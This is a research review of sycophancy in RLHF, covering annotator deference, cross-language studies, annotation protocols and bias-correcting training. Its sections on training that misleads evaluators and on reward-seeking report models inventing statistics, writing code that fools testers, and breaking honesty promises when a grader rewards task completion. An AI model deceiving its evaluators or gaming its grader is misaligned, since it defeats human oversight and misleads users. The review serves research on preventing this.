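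This is compatible with the later audit, which also found a clear but modest preference for agreement in HH-RLHF. In the audit, much of that preference was for agreeing with claims that deserved agreement. Sharma and colleagues also found that truthful answers had an advantage, so the data reward both truth and agreement, and the two conflict only when the user is wrong.

One of the 23 features, an authoritative and assertive tone, predicted annotators' choices better than agreement did in some versions of the analysis. These annotators lived in the United States, so people don't need to come from a country with a high power distance score to reward assertiveness.

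People seem to like agreement more when their own behavior is at issue. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants took the point of view of a user whom most people had judged to be in the wrong, and rated an AI's reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both, participants rated the sycophantic version about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, even though it left them less inclined to repair the relationship.

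Participants in the second experiment judged replies about themselves, so their ratings resemble an ordinary user's thumbs-up more than a paid annotator's label. Training on such clicks would probably give a model a stronger preference for agreement than training on paid annotators' ratings of strangers' conversations. The experiments did not compare cultures.

### Does the bias reach the trained model?

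A preference in the labels doesn't always survive training. Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy as they optimized answers against Claude 2's reward model, which was trained partly on HH-RLHF. One kind, repeating a user's mistake (such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet), became more common during reinforcement learning but less common when they used the reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had contributed to it.

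Shapira and colleagues offer one explanation for such mixed results. They took questions in which a user suggests or defends a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. The overall effect of training therefore depends on which kinds of questions it includes.

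Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to testing deferential labels directly, but with an AI judge in place of human annotators. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. For each value, they trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with a judge that rewarded the value and one with a judge that rewarded its opposite. In the rubric for social harmony, they instructed the judge to favor answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

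After 1,000 training steps, models whose judges prized the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference was small, but it went in the same direction for all 20 values and grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. For 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

This is good evidence that a judge's reluctance to see the user contradicted can carry over to the trained model. It is weaker evidence of the likely size of the effect from people, who vary more than a single judge following a fixed rubric. The judges also favored deference to the user, while an annotator who defers to the model would reward something else.

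### Training that misleads evaluators

A model can also learn to exploit the weaknesses of the people who judge it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after training. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

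Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often. For questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a different reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The evaluators were trying to judge correctly. They earned more for correct judgments, used the full three minutes on the passages, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But training had made the model better at making errors look right. It invented statistics, kept its arguments consistent, and wrote tangled code that still passed the evaluators' simple tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward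 caused the problem.

Wen and colleagues did not measure deference, and all the people who evaluated the passages were native English speakers. Their study is relevant here because training rewards a model for the tricks its annotators miss. If annotators rarely challenge an answer that cites statistics, a model can earn more reward by inventing them. The same people would then label the next round of answers, whose mistakes would be more persuasive, so the bias could grow with each round. That is plausible, but Wen and colleagues trained for only one round.

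#### Can a model learn what its grader wants?

The models in that study may have picked up misleading habits without knowing who was judging them. A more capable model could form beliefs about its grader and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed.

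The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they had described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The description of the grader therefore had a much larger effect on the model's behavior later in training.

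If models respond to human annotators in the same way, a model trained on deferential feedback might learn that its judges seldom question confident claims, and then bluff even on subjects that no annotator labeled. It might become more careful if it learned instead that its judges check facts. Neither possibility has direct support yet, because this study used an automated grader, and the models learned about it from documents rather than from labels.

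### Sycophancy in Hindi and other languages

Models can be more sycophantic in one language than in another, and the annotators' culture is one possible explanation. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (Sattigeri, 2026) tested four open models on 50 English prompts and 50 matching Hindi prompts adapted to Indian culture. For each prompt, the model chose between an answer that agreed with the user and one meant to be more accurate. The models chose the agreeing answer 12 to 16 percentage points more often in Hindi.

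Sattigeri also tested one of the models, Qwen 2.5-Coder, on literal Hindi translations. The model chose the agreeing answer for none of the 50 English prompts, one of the literal translations and eight of the adapted prompts, so Hindi by itself made almost no difference. The adaptation mostly made the prompts more formal and deferential, for example by replacing an informal "I think" with a formal "I believe". Since the formal phrase can also make the user sound more certain, the model may have been responding to the user's confidence rather than to Indian culture.

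The benchmark has weak items too. In one, the user correctly says that India has 28 states, but the test counts the answer "India has only 28 states" as sycophantic. With so few prompts, a handful of such items could noticeably change the results.

Even a solid difference between languages would be weak evidence about annotators, because they also influence how a model behaves in languages other than their own. The Filipinos and Bangladeshis who worked on InstructGPT judged mostly English text, so any deference on their part would have affected the model's English. A model's behavior in Hindi also depends on the Hindi text in its pre-training data, how much of its later training was in Hindi, and the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models,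 without any change in training.

Comparisons of more languages don't show a consistent cultural pattern either. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, gave three older models 353 opinions on topics such as abortion and climate change, in six languages. The table shows how often each model agreed in four of them:

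| Model | Arabic | French | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 12% | 3% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36% | 43% | 11% | 2% |

Two of the three models agreed most in Arabic, but Gemini agreed most in French. Two of the three agreed least in Portuguese, although Brazil's power distance score is well above the United States'. The prompts also attributed each opinion to a friend of the user, so agreement wasn't necessarily sycophancy toward the user.

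Differences between developers' training data could explain these results even if the annotators did not differ. If deferential annotators had made a model equally more agreeable in every language, a comparison between languages would not show the effect.

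## How can feedback be collected so that annotators contradict the model?

Clients can probably get annotators to contradict a model more often by asking them to find mistakes, having them answer each question before they see the model's answer, and making it no more work to flag an answer than to approve it. Having annotators answer first has the best experimental support, but most of those experiments involved people taking advice from an AI, which isn't quite the same as judging its answers.

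Researchers have compared cultures on hardly any of these choices:

| Choice | Closest evidence | Compared between cultures? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing countries within each item | None on catching errors | No, inferred |
| Local coordinators | Interviews about videos in Bangalore | Only groups within India |
| Hiding the source | Suggested labels with and without the word "AI" | No, inferred |
| Saying that errors are expected | Nothing that isolates it | No, inferred |
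| Answering before seeing the model's answer | Several experiments with AI advice | No |
| Claim-by-claim checking, equal confidence | Nothing direct | No, inferred |
| Single ratings instead of pairs | Students' ratings, and AI judges | No |
| Paying for verified catches | A bonus for top performers | No, inferred |
| Hiding other people's ratings | Songs for a shared playlist | Yes, India and the United Kingdom |

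### Recruitment

If annotators in Manila and Chicago judge different answers and the Manila group flags fewer errors, the client can't tell whether that group was more reluctant to flag errors or had fewer to find. Sending every item to annotators in several countries solves this. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues balanced their annotators by age, gender and ethnicity in each of five countries, but balancing a pool this way doesn't ensure that annotators in different countries judge the same answers.

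Mixing annotators from different countries only helps if the client checks every answer that gets even one flag. Suppose three annotators independently judge a wrong answer, and each has an even chance of flagging it. At least one will flag it 87.5% of the time, but a majority will do so only 50% of the time. Acting on single flags also produces false alarms that somebody has to check. If each annotator flags 10% of correct answers, 27% of correct answers will get at least one flag.

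The client also needs to know where annotators really come from. *Anomalous responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (O'Brochta and Parikh) reports a survey of Indian workers on the platform in which 3% claimed to be in the United States. More worryingly, 26% passed the questions researchers use to detect foreign workers.

#### Local coordinators

A local coordinator can narrow the social distance between annotators and a foreign client. In advice published by ICTworks, the Bangalore researchers recommend minimizing the differences between interviewers and participants. Their results give this some support, since drivers chose a foreign interviewer's video more often than a local one's.

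Closeness can also discourage criticism. Shenoy and Lybbert, in *Implementer Desirability Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied a farming program that had driven farmers away from the crops it was meant to promote. Reminding participants of the evaluation led them to change what they bought and planted enough to cancel out the bad result. Organizations with strong community ties often run such programs, and people may go to real expense to make them look good. An annotator who likes the coordinator might likewise be reluctant to criticize the coordinator's project. It seems safer for coordinators to explain the task and solve problems, but not to score the work or decide who gets paid.

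#### Should clients hire skeptics?

*Bias in the Loop*, a randomized experiment with 2,784 annotators in the United States, provides the best evidence on who catches an AI's errors. Each annotator checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures, so they knew which were wrong. A week earlier, 1,230 of the annotators had answered a survey about AI and automation.

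Annotators who liked AI less missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. But these skeptics also rejected more correct figures. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so the test favored people who flag many figures as wrong.

Suppose a skeptic flags 80% of wrong answers and 35% of correct ones, while an enthusiast flags 65% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. If four in seven answers are wrong, the skeptic judges 74% of answers correctly and the enthusiast 71%. If only one in five is wrong, the skeptic's accuracy falls to 68% and the enthusiast's rises to 77%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that skeptics would be better annotators for a model that is usually right.

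Hiring only skeptics could also change which countries annotators come from, since people in emerging economies report more trust in AI. *Bias in the Loop* recommends measuring attitudes where possible and recruiting a varied group.

### Framing

Hiding that suggestions came from an AI probably makes little difference. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 annotators assign themes to quotes from community conversations. Without help, a majority of annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed for the main set of quotes. When other annotators saw the proposals, the figure was 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Annotators found the proposals about equally helpful whether they were called "suggested tags" or "suggested tags from AI". This fits the earlier face recognition experiment, in which verdicts attributed to a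 human and to a computer had the same influence.

Hiding whose model it is may matter more. In their slides on the Bangalore study, Dell and colleagues advise researchers to dissociate themselves from any one design. A client can do this by leaving its name off the task and mixing in answers from other models. Inventing a rival company as the author would be a mistake, because annotators who discovered the lie would have reason to doubt the other instructions, including any promise that criticism is safe.

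Presenting each answer as a draft and asking annotators to find its mistakes should make contradicting the model part of their job. Nobody appears to have tested this on annotators, but the farming study suggests a risk in requests like "Help us evaluate our new assistant", which remind people that they are judging someone's project.

#### Telling annotators to expect errors

Warning annotators that some answers are wrong gives them permission to object, but the effect of such a warning is unknown. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which all 70 American physicians were told that the AI could make mistakes and were encouraged to challenge it, so there was no unwarned group for comparison.

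Early experience with a model might also matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show whether they contributed to the drop.

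*Bias in the Loop* showed some annotators three correct suggestions first and others three wrong ones, which made no meaningful difference to how they judged the rest. A practice round with a few errors takes little effort, but on this evidence clients shouldn't expect much from it. Telling annotators the exact error rate has a drawback, because they may keep flagging suggestions until they reach the expected number.

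### Answering first

If annotators write down their own answer before seeing the model's, they have something to compare it with. An annotator who has just written "1648" will notice an answer that dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1658. The client also gets a record of what the annotator believed, which helps to tell ignorance from deference.

Psychologists call designs like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 crowdworkers in the United States. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before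 they saw the suggestion.

When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, participants responded as follows:

| Design | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Cognitive forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points of accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. The benefit may come from any pause long enough to form an opinion, so a client who can't afford written answers could try a delay instead.

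#### Do the results hold up elsewhere?

Later studies mostly agree that people who answer first follow an AI less, but this isn't always an improvement. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found that participants reading medical images were less likely to agree with an AI after recording a provisional answer, whether or not its advice was accurate. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A literature review in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that experts also made less use of accurate advice if they had answered first. Similarly, an annotator who has committed to a wrong answer could mark the model's correct answer as wrong.

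Physicians in Everett's study scored 85% overall when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they did 8.9 percentage points better when the AI went first. The AI alone outscored physicians using ordinary resources, so agreeing with it was usually a good idea. But clients who ask for errors want annotators to contradict the model, because they care most about the cases where it is wrong.

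Shopping research also supports showing the AI's view later. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when people saw them first, and much less when people had already read the reviews. This is a reason to let annotators read the source document before the model's summary of it.

#### Questions that make people think

Written answers don't work well for long replies with no single correct answer. A client could instead ask annotators a question about the reply. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, though participants found it more helpful.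 Combining the two questions was no improvement and may have been worse.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that reflective questions prompted more critical thinking, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

Buçinca's participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A client should therefore choose between designs by counting caught errors, because annotators could prefer a less effective design. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from cognitive forcing than others did. None of these experiments compared cultures, so it is unclear whether answering first would help most where people defer most. Someone who notices that their answer conflicts with the model's may still defer to the model.

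Clients should avoid showing annotators a suggested verdict. In Schroeder's experiment, all five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they hadn't seen them, and on 38% when the interface had already highlighted them. The annotators were agreeing with the model, which can look like better agreement with each other. Using the assisted labels as the standard also raised GPT-4's average accuracy score from 0.47 to 0.79, though its labels hadn't changed.

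### The form of the task

#### Checking one claim at a time

Annotators may find it easier to contradict the model if they judge each claim in an answer separately, because marking one date as wrong is a smaller objection than rejecting a fluent page. If they give a single verdict on an answer with nine true statements and one false one, they may rely on their general impression, as Hosking's annotators seem to have done when they marked irrelevant answers as less factual. The advice on ICTworks to ask participants for facts instead of opinions is consistent with this approach.

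The case for splitting an answer into claims is an inference, and *Bias in the Loop* shows one limit. Its annotators had only one figure to check at a time. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. Splitting an answer into claims doesn't give annotators knowledge they lack. It also takes longer, and annotators can miss an important omission when every claim is true.

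#### Flagging without having to fix

Many projects ask annotators who flag an error to write the correction, which makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. *Bias in the Loop* tested the effect by asking half its annotators for the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong.

Those annotators flagged fewer figures, missing more errors but also flagging fewer correct figures by mistake. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison (68% against 66%) and no different once the researchers controlled for annotators' characteristics. The extra work apparently made people want to be surer before they flagged anything, which in signal detection theory is a higher threshold.

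Whether to require annotators to correct the errors they flag depends on the client. If an expert will check every flag, missed errors usually do more harm than false alarms, and requiring corrections is a bad idea. The researchers suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them. Asking for a one-line reason with every verdict, including approvals, might also work because approving and flagging would then take equal effort, but approvals would take longer.

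#### Single ratings or pairs?

Clients usually ask for comparisons because they assume people find them easier to make consistently. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this assumption with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. Students rated each answer separately from 1 to 5 and chose between the two answers in each pair at another time. Two students judged each item.

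Students agreed on which answer was better to about the same degree in both formats. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38 for preferences inferred from single ratings and 0.40 for direct comparisons. But when the same student judged the same pair in both formats, the preferences matched exactly only 60% of the time. The format changes the labels even though it doesn't change how much people agree. Agreement also doesn't measure missed errors, because two annotators who believe the same false claim agree perfectly.

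Rating answers one at a time may reduce the influence of a confident tone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used language models as judges and rewrote the answer each judge had liked less. Making that answer more assertive changed the judge's preference in 35.5% of cases when the judge compared the answers side by side, but in only 9.0% when it scored them separately. When answers were of equal quality, judges gave tied scores 85–93% of the time if they scored them separately, but almost always picked a winner if they compared them in pairs.

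Those judges weren't people, and rating answers one at a time is unlikely to remove the effect in people. Hosking's human annotators rated quality on a scale of 1 to 5 and still gave assertive answers higher marks. Separate scores are also often tied, so they may miss small real differences. When the aim is to find errors, a reasonable compromise is to have annotators flag errors in each answer on its own and then ask which answer they prefer.

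#### Rewriting answers to equal confidence

If tone hides errors, the client can remove differences in tone by having a model rewrite every answer as plain statements. Annotators then have only the content to judge. No experiment seems to have tested this method on annotators, but the idea follows from Hosking's finding that annotators reported far fewer errors in assertive answers.

Rewriting can introduce new mistakes, so somebody has to check that the claims haven't changed. And if rewriting removes the hedges from every answer annotators see, the data can't teach the model when to hedge. Zhang and colleagues describe the same difficulty with values. When they sampled four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values, so people usually had no such answer to choose. Asking a model to write four deliberately different answers raised this to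 60%. A client could similarly have annotators flag errors in the rewritten answers, then show versions with different levels of confidence to people who know which claims are true.

### Pay and feedback

Performance pay made no meaningful difference in *Bias in the Loop*. Annotators earned £1.95 for the task, and half could win another £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that annotators may already have been doing their best.

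Paying for each verified catch is a different incentive, because every annotator can earn it. Paying only for catches would be a mistake, since annotators could collect the whole bonus by flagging everything. Deducting money for false flags would bring back the fear of contradicting the model. A client can avoid both by rewarding correct approvals as well. Suppose it pays 20 cents for catching a known error and 5 cents for approving an answer known to be correct. If *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong, flagging pays better when:

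20*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.20

Annotators then earn the most on average by flagging anything with more than a one in five chance of being wrong, and they never lose money for a mistake. With equal payments, the threshold would be one in two. These thresholds come from arithmetic rather than evidence, and real annotators may not respond so precisely.

If annotators fear having their work rejected, protecting reasoned disagreement could matter more than the bonus. The client can promise never to reject work over a flag that comes with a checkable reason, even if the flag turns out to be wrong. Some annotators will invent reasons, so the client needs to read a sample of them.

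The client can plant known errors in the task and tell annotators within seconds when they flag one. An annotator who hesitantly objected to a confident answer would then have evidence that objecting is welcome. *Bias in the Loop* proposes placing planted items throughout a task as future research, so this method is untested. Annotators may learn to recognize planted errors and check the other answers less carefully, particularly if the planted errors are cruder than the model's own. The client should also remove the planted answers before training, or the model will be rewarded for known mistakes that annotators approved.

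### Privacy from peers and supervisors

Annotators should not see one another's ratings before giving their own. The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* summarizes a large randomized experiment on a social news site, in which a positive prior rating made later positive ratings 32% more likely. Positive ratings accumulated and raised final scores by an average of 25%, whereas users tended to correct ratings that researchers had made falsely negative. If annotators behave the same way, an early approval of a wrong answer would raise its final score.

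Whether to hide other annotators' ratings is the one choice with a direct comparison between cultures. In *To flip or not to flip* (Ferwerda, 2022), groups decided online whether to add songs to a playlist, and participants could revise their ratings after seeing those of other members. People from India conformed far more than people from the United Kingdom. Hiding ratings should therefore matter more in an Indian pool, although a song has no right answer. The result could also reflect individualism, which predicted conformity better than power distance did in Bond and Smith's meta-analysis.

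A client might instead use peers to encourage criticism. In *You Can Always Do Better!*, Vashistha, Okeke and colleagues (2018) studied how social proof, the tendency to take other people's behavior as a guide to one's own, affects participants' response bias. Annotation instructions could include comments from earlier annotators in the same country pointing out a model's mistakes. These comments should be about answers other than the one being rated, since otherwise annotators would just defer to their colleagues instead of the model.

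Privacy from supervisors is harder to arrange, because someone has to pay annotators and detect fraud. An outside company could hold the list linking names to labels, while local managers see only hours worked and tasks completed. Managers couldn't coach annotators on mistakes they can't see, so the software would have to give that feedback. The evidence that privacy reduces conformity is mixed, and Bond and Smith suspected that it helps least in collectivist cultures.

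### A protocol for 1,000 items

The following plan is for short factual answers in one language, judged by annotators in three countries. Only some of its choices have been tested, so it includes its own comparison.

1. **Answers.** Experts confirm that 400 answers are correct, then put one realistic error in 200 of them, copied from mistakes the model really makes. The other 600 answers come straight from the model. A model rewrites all 1,000 in the same plain tone, because rewriting only some would reveal which ones the experts had handled.
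2. **People.** The client recruits 60 annotators in each country through at least two platforms. Everyone judges 50 answers, including about 10 with seeded errors and 10 known to be correct. Three people from each country judge every answer, for 9,000 judgments in total. A week earlier, annotators complete questionnaires on AI and on acceptance of hierarchy.
3. **Instructions.** The task asks annotators to find mistakes in drafts, at least a fifth of which contain one. It doesn't name the source. Ten practice answers, half of them wrong, come with immediate feedback.
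4. **Order.** A random half of the annotators in each country write their own answer, or "don't know", before seeing the draft. The other half see it immediately.
5. **Verdict.** Annotators mark each claim as right, wrong or uncertain, say how sure they are, and give a one-line reason either way. They don't have to write a correction.
6. **Pay.** Everyone gets a guaranteed hourly wage. The bonus of 20 cents per catch and 5 cents per correct approval applies to the 400 known answers and comes to at most about $2.50 each, or $450 for the batch. Annotators learn their results only at the end, because feedback during the batch would change the hit rate the client is trying to measure.
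7. **Privacy and checking.** Annotators can't see one another's verdicts, and coordinators can't see anyone's. An independent expert checks every ordinary answer with at least one flag, plus a sample of those with none. The client keeps all nine verdicts on each answer.

At two minutes per judgment, the batch takes 300 hours of annotators' time, plus the time spent writing first answers.

#### How many seeded errors?

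To estimate a pool's hit rate, *H*, to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the client needs this many judgments of seeded errors:

*n* = 1.96² × *H*(1 − *H*) / 0.05² × design effect

The design effect accounts for judgments that aren't fully independent, as when one careless annotator misses several errors. It is 1 if the judgments are independent. *Bias in the Loop* used 1.25 when planning its sample, based on earlier annotations of similar tables.

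| True hit rate | Judgments if independent | Judgments with a design effect of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 481 |
| 80% | 246 | 308 |
| 90% | 139 | 173 |

A client that doesn't know the hit rate should plan for 50%, the worst case. With three annotators per country judging each answer, 481 judgments require 161 seeded errors. The protocol's 200 errors provide 600 judgments per country, for a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

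The spare judgments are useful because errors vary so much in difficulty that the client learns less from three judgments of the same error than from judgments of three different errors. With 600 judgments, the margin stays within five points as long as the design effect is no higher than 1.56. For a single hit rate across all three countries, the formula gives a minimum of only 54 seeded errors, since nine people judge each one. But 54 errors would be a small sample of the mistakes a model can make.

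The client can estimate the false-alarm rate with the same precision from the 200 answers known to be correct, and then calculate each pool's sensitivity and threshold. Across all countries, each half of the answering-first comparison has 900 judgments of seeded errors, enough to estimate the difference in hit rates to within about five points.

Comparing two countries takes more data. If the client knows each country's hit rate to within five percentage points, it knows the difference only to within about seven. Measuring that difference to within five points would take twice as many judgments, or 321 seeded errors.

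## Can deference be corrected after collection, and should it be?

Clients can remove much of a shared preference for assertive answers when they train a model, but they have to decide for themselves how much of that preference is bias. They can't recover doubts that annotators never recorded. Correction is easiest to justify for judgments of fact, whereas a preference about tone may be what the client wanted to learn.

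### Giving each annotator a bias term

Ordinary preference training treats every choice as evidence of quality. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each annotator's liking for some feature of the answers. For assertiveness, the formula would be:

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = sigmoid[(r_A + θ_k × a_A) − (r_B + θ_k × a_B)]

Here r is an answer's quality, a is 1 for an assertive answer and 0 for a hesitant one, and θ_k is the bonus that annotator k gives to assertiveness. If both answers are equally assertive, the bonus cancels out, so those comparisons show what annotators think of the content. Comparisons between an assertive and a hesitant answer also reflect the bonus.

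The method has four steps:

1. The client writes a rule that a computer can apply to label each answer, such as whether it contains a hedge.
2. Training starts from the reference model, which is the model before it has learned from preferences, with every bias term at zero.
3. Each comparison adjusts both the model and the bias terms. An annotator's bias is a shared average plus a personal deviation.
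4. The client discards the bias terms and keeps the model.

With a separate reward model, the client would estimate r and θ together, then drop θ before training the assistant.

In step 3, a choice has less influence on the model if the annotator's bias already explains it. Suppose an annotator's estimated bias is 1.4 and the model currently rates two answers equally. The annotator's choice gets a weight of 0.20 if they pick the assertive answer and 0.80 if they pick the hesitant one. Ordinary Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) would give either choice a weight of 0.50.

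#### How well does it work?

Nobody appears to have tried this on assertiveness. Ferrara and colleagues tested it on names, length and formatting. In the main experiment, they signed answers with first names and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favor names associated with women and with Black Americans. The smaller of their two main models initially gave women's names a probability of 0.50. Ordinary DPO raised this to 0.96, while DPO with the bias terms raised it to about 0.55. Across both kinds of name and both models, the method removed 81–95% of the shift. This was a favorable test, because the simulated annotators chose according to the same formula the method assumes.

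The results with real annotators were more modest. In a public dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 people, annotators favored longer answers. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer, and the bias terms removed about half of the increase. Removing half may be enough, since longer answers are sometimes better. A model that has learned the bias should predict annotators' choices better when the two answers differ in length. With the bias terms, this advantage fell from 12.6 percentage points to 2 or less.

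The client has to name every feature that matters. When Ferrara and colleagues specified only one of the two biases in the simulated data, the method removed 28% of that bias and almost none of the other. A client who corrected for hedges but not for length or citations might therefore leave much of the problem in place.

The formula also assumes that deference only adds a bonus for assertiveness. If deferential annotators also give correctness half its usual weight, removing the bonus still leaves correct answers with only half the lead they should have.

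### Where is zero?

The method's main limitation is that preference data determine only the differences between annotators' biases. Suppose assertiveness has no value in itself, and two annotators have biases of 0.2 and 0.8 toward it. Given two answers that differ only in tone, they choose the assertive one 55% and 69% of the time. They would choose it at the same rates if assertiveness were worth 0.2 and their biases were 0 and 0.6. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains for any number of annotators and comparisons, so collecting more preferences can't resolve it.

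The choice of zero can decide whether the trained model prefers the truth. Suppose again that correctness is worth 1.0 to everybody, while confidence is worth 0.4 to a less deferential pool of annotators and 1.4 to a more deferential one. Every row of this table fits their choices equally well:

| Value assigned to assertiveness | Bias of less deferential pool | Bias of more deferential pool | Lead of a correct, hesitant answer over a wrong, assertive one |
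|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | +1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| 1.4 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.4 |

A client who treats its less deferential annotators as the unbiased standard has chosen the second row. If those annotators are American, the correction treats their own preference for assertiveness, which appeared in Anthropic's early data, as a judgment of quality and leaves it in the model. It removes as bias only the amount by which the other country's annotators prefer assertiveness more.

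By default, the method of Ferrara and colleagues leaves the model about as assertive as the reference model, so any overconfidence in the reference model will remain. The client can instead set a target, such as equal probabilities for men's and women's names. But assertiveness has no such natural target, because a model should sound sure only as often as it has good reason to.

Items with known answers can supply the missing zero point. The client could show annotators two versions of the same false statement, one assertive and one hesitant. Confidence doesn't make a false statement better, so any average preference for the assertive version is bias. The ordinary comparisons already fix the differences between annotators, so only one number is missing for the whole pool. About 1,000 judgments of these pairs would be enough to estimate it to within roughly 0.13. Ferrara and colleagues suggest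 a similar anchor, a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased, but haven't tested it.

The client couldn't learn from false statements alone how much assertiveness is worth when an answer is right. A correct answer is more useful if it is stated plainly rather than hesitantly, so the client would probably want separate values for assertiveness in correct and incorrect answers. The client also has the correct version of any seeded error, so it could use the two versions to get both values.

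### Would reweighting or filtering be simpler?

Reweighting by country gives labels from some countries more influence than labels from others. This makes sense when a country has too few annotators, but it can't remove a bias that every country shares. In the example above, giving the two pools equal weight leaves the correct answer with a lead of about 0.1. Ignoring the more deferential pool raises the lead only to 0.6, and the client loses everything else those annotators know.

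Ferrara and colleagues tested a more sophisticated reweighting method, which gives more weight to whichever group of annotators the model currently fits worst. It removed only 4–18% of the bias toward names.

#### Dropping inconsistent annotators

A client could also exclude annotators whose answers seem unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels don't express a stable preference. One annotator in the PRISM dataset saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

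To see how much inconsistent annotators matter, they used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. They compared the variation in each annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the variation across randomly chosen prompts. According to the abstract, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

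This figure looks too high given the counts in the appendix. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded the majority's verdict on each of 150 prompts. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The abstract's figure of about one in five may be the sum of the two counts, which is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, filtering for the more consistent annotators changed 11.3% of the verdicts.

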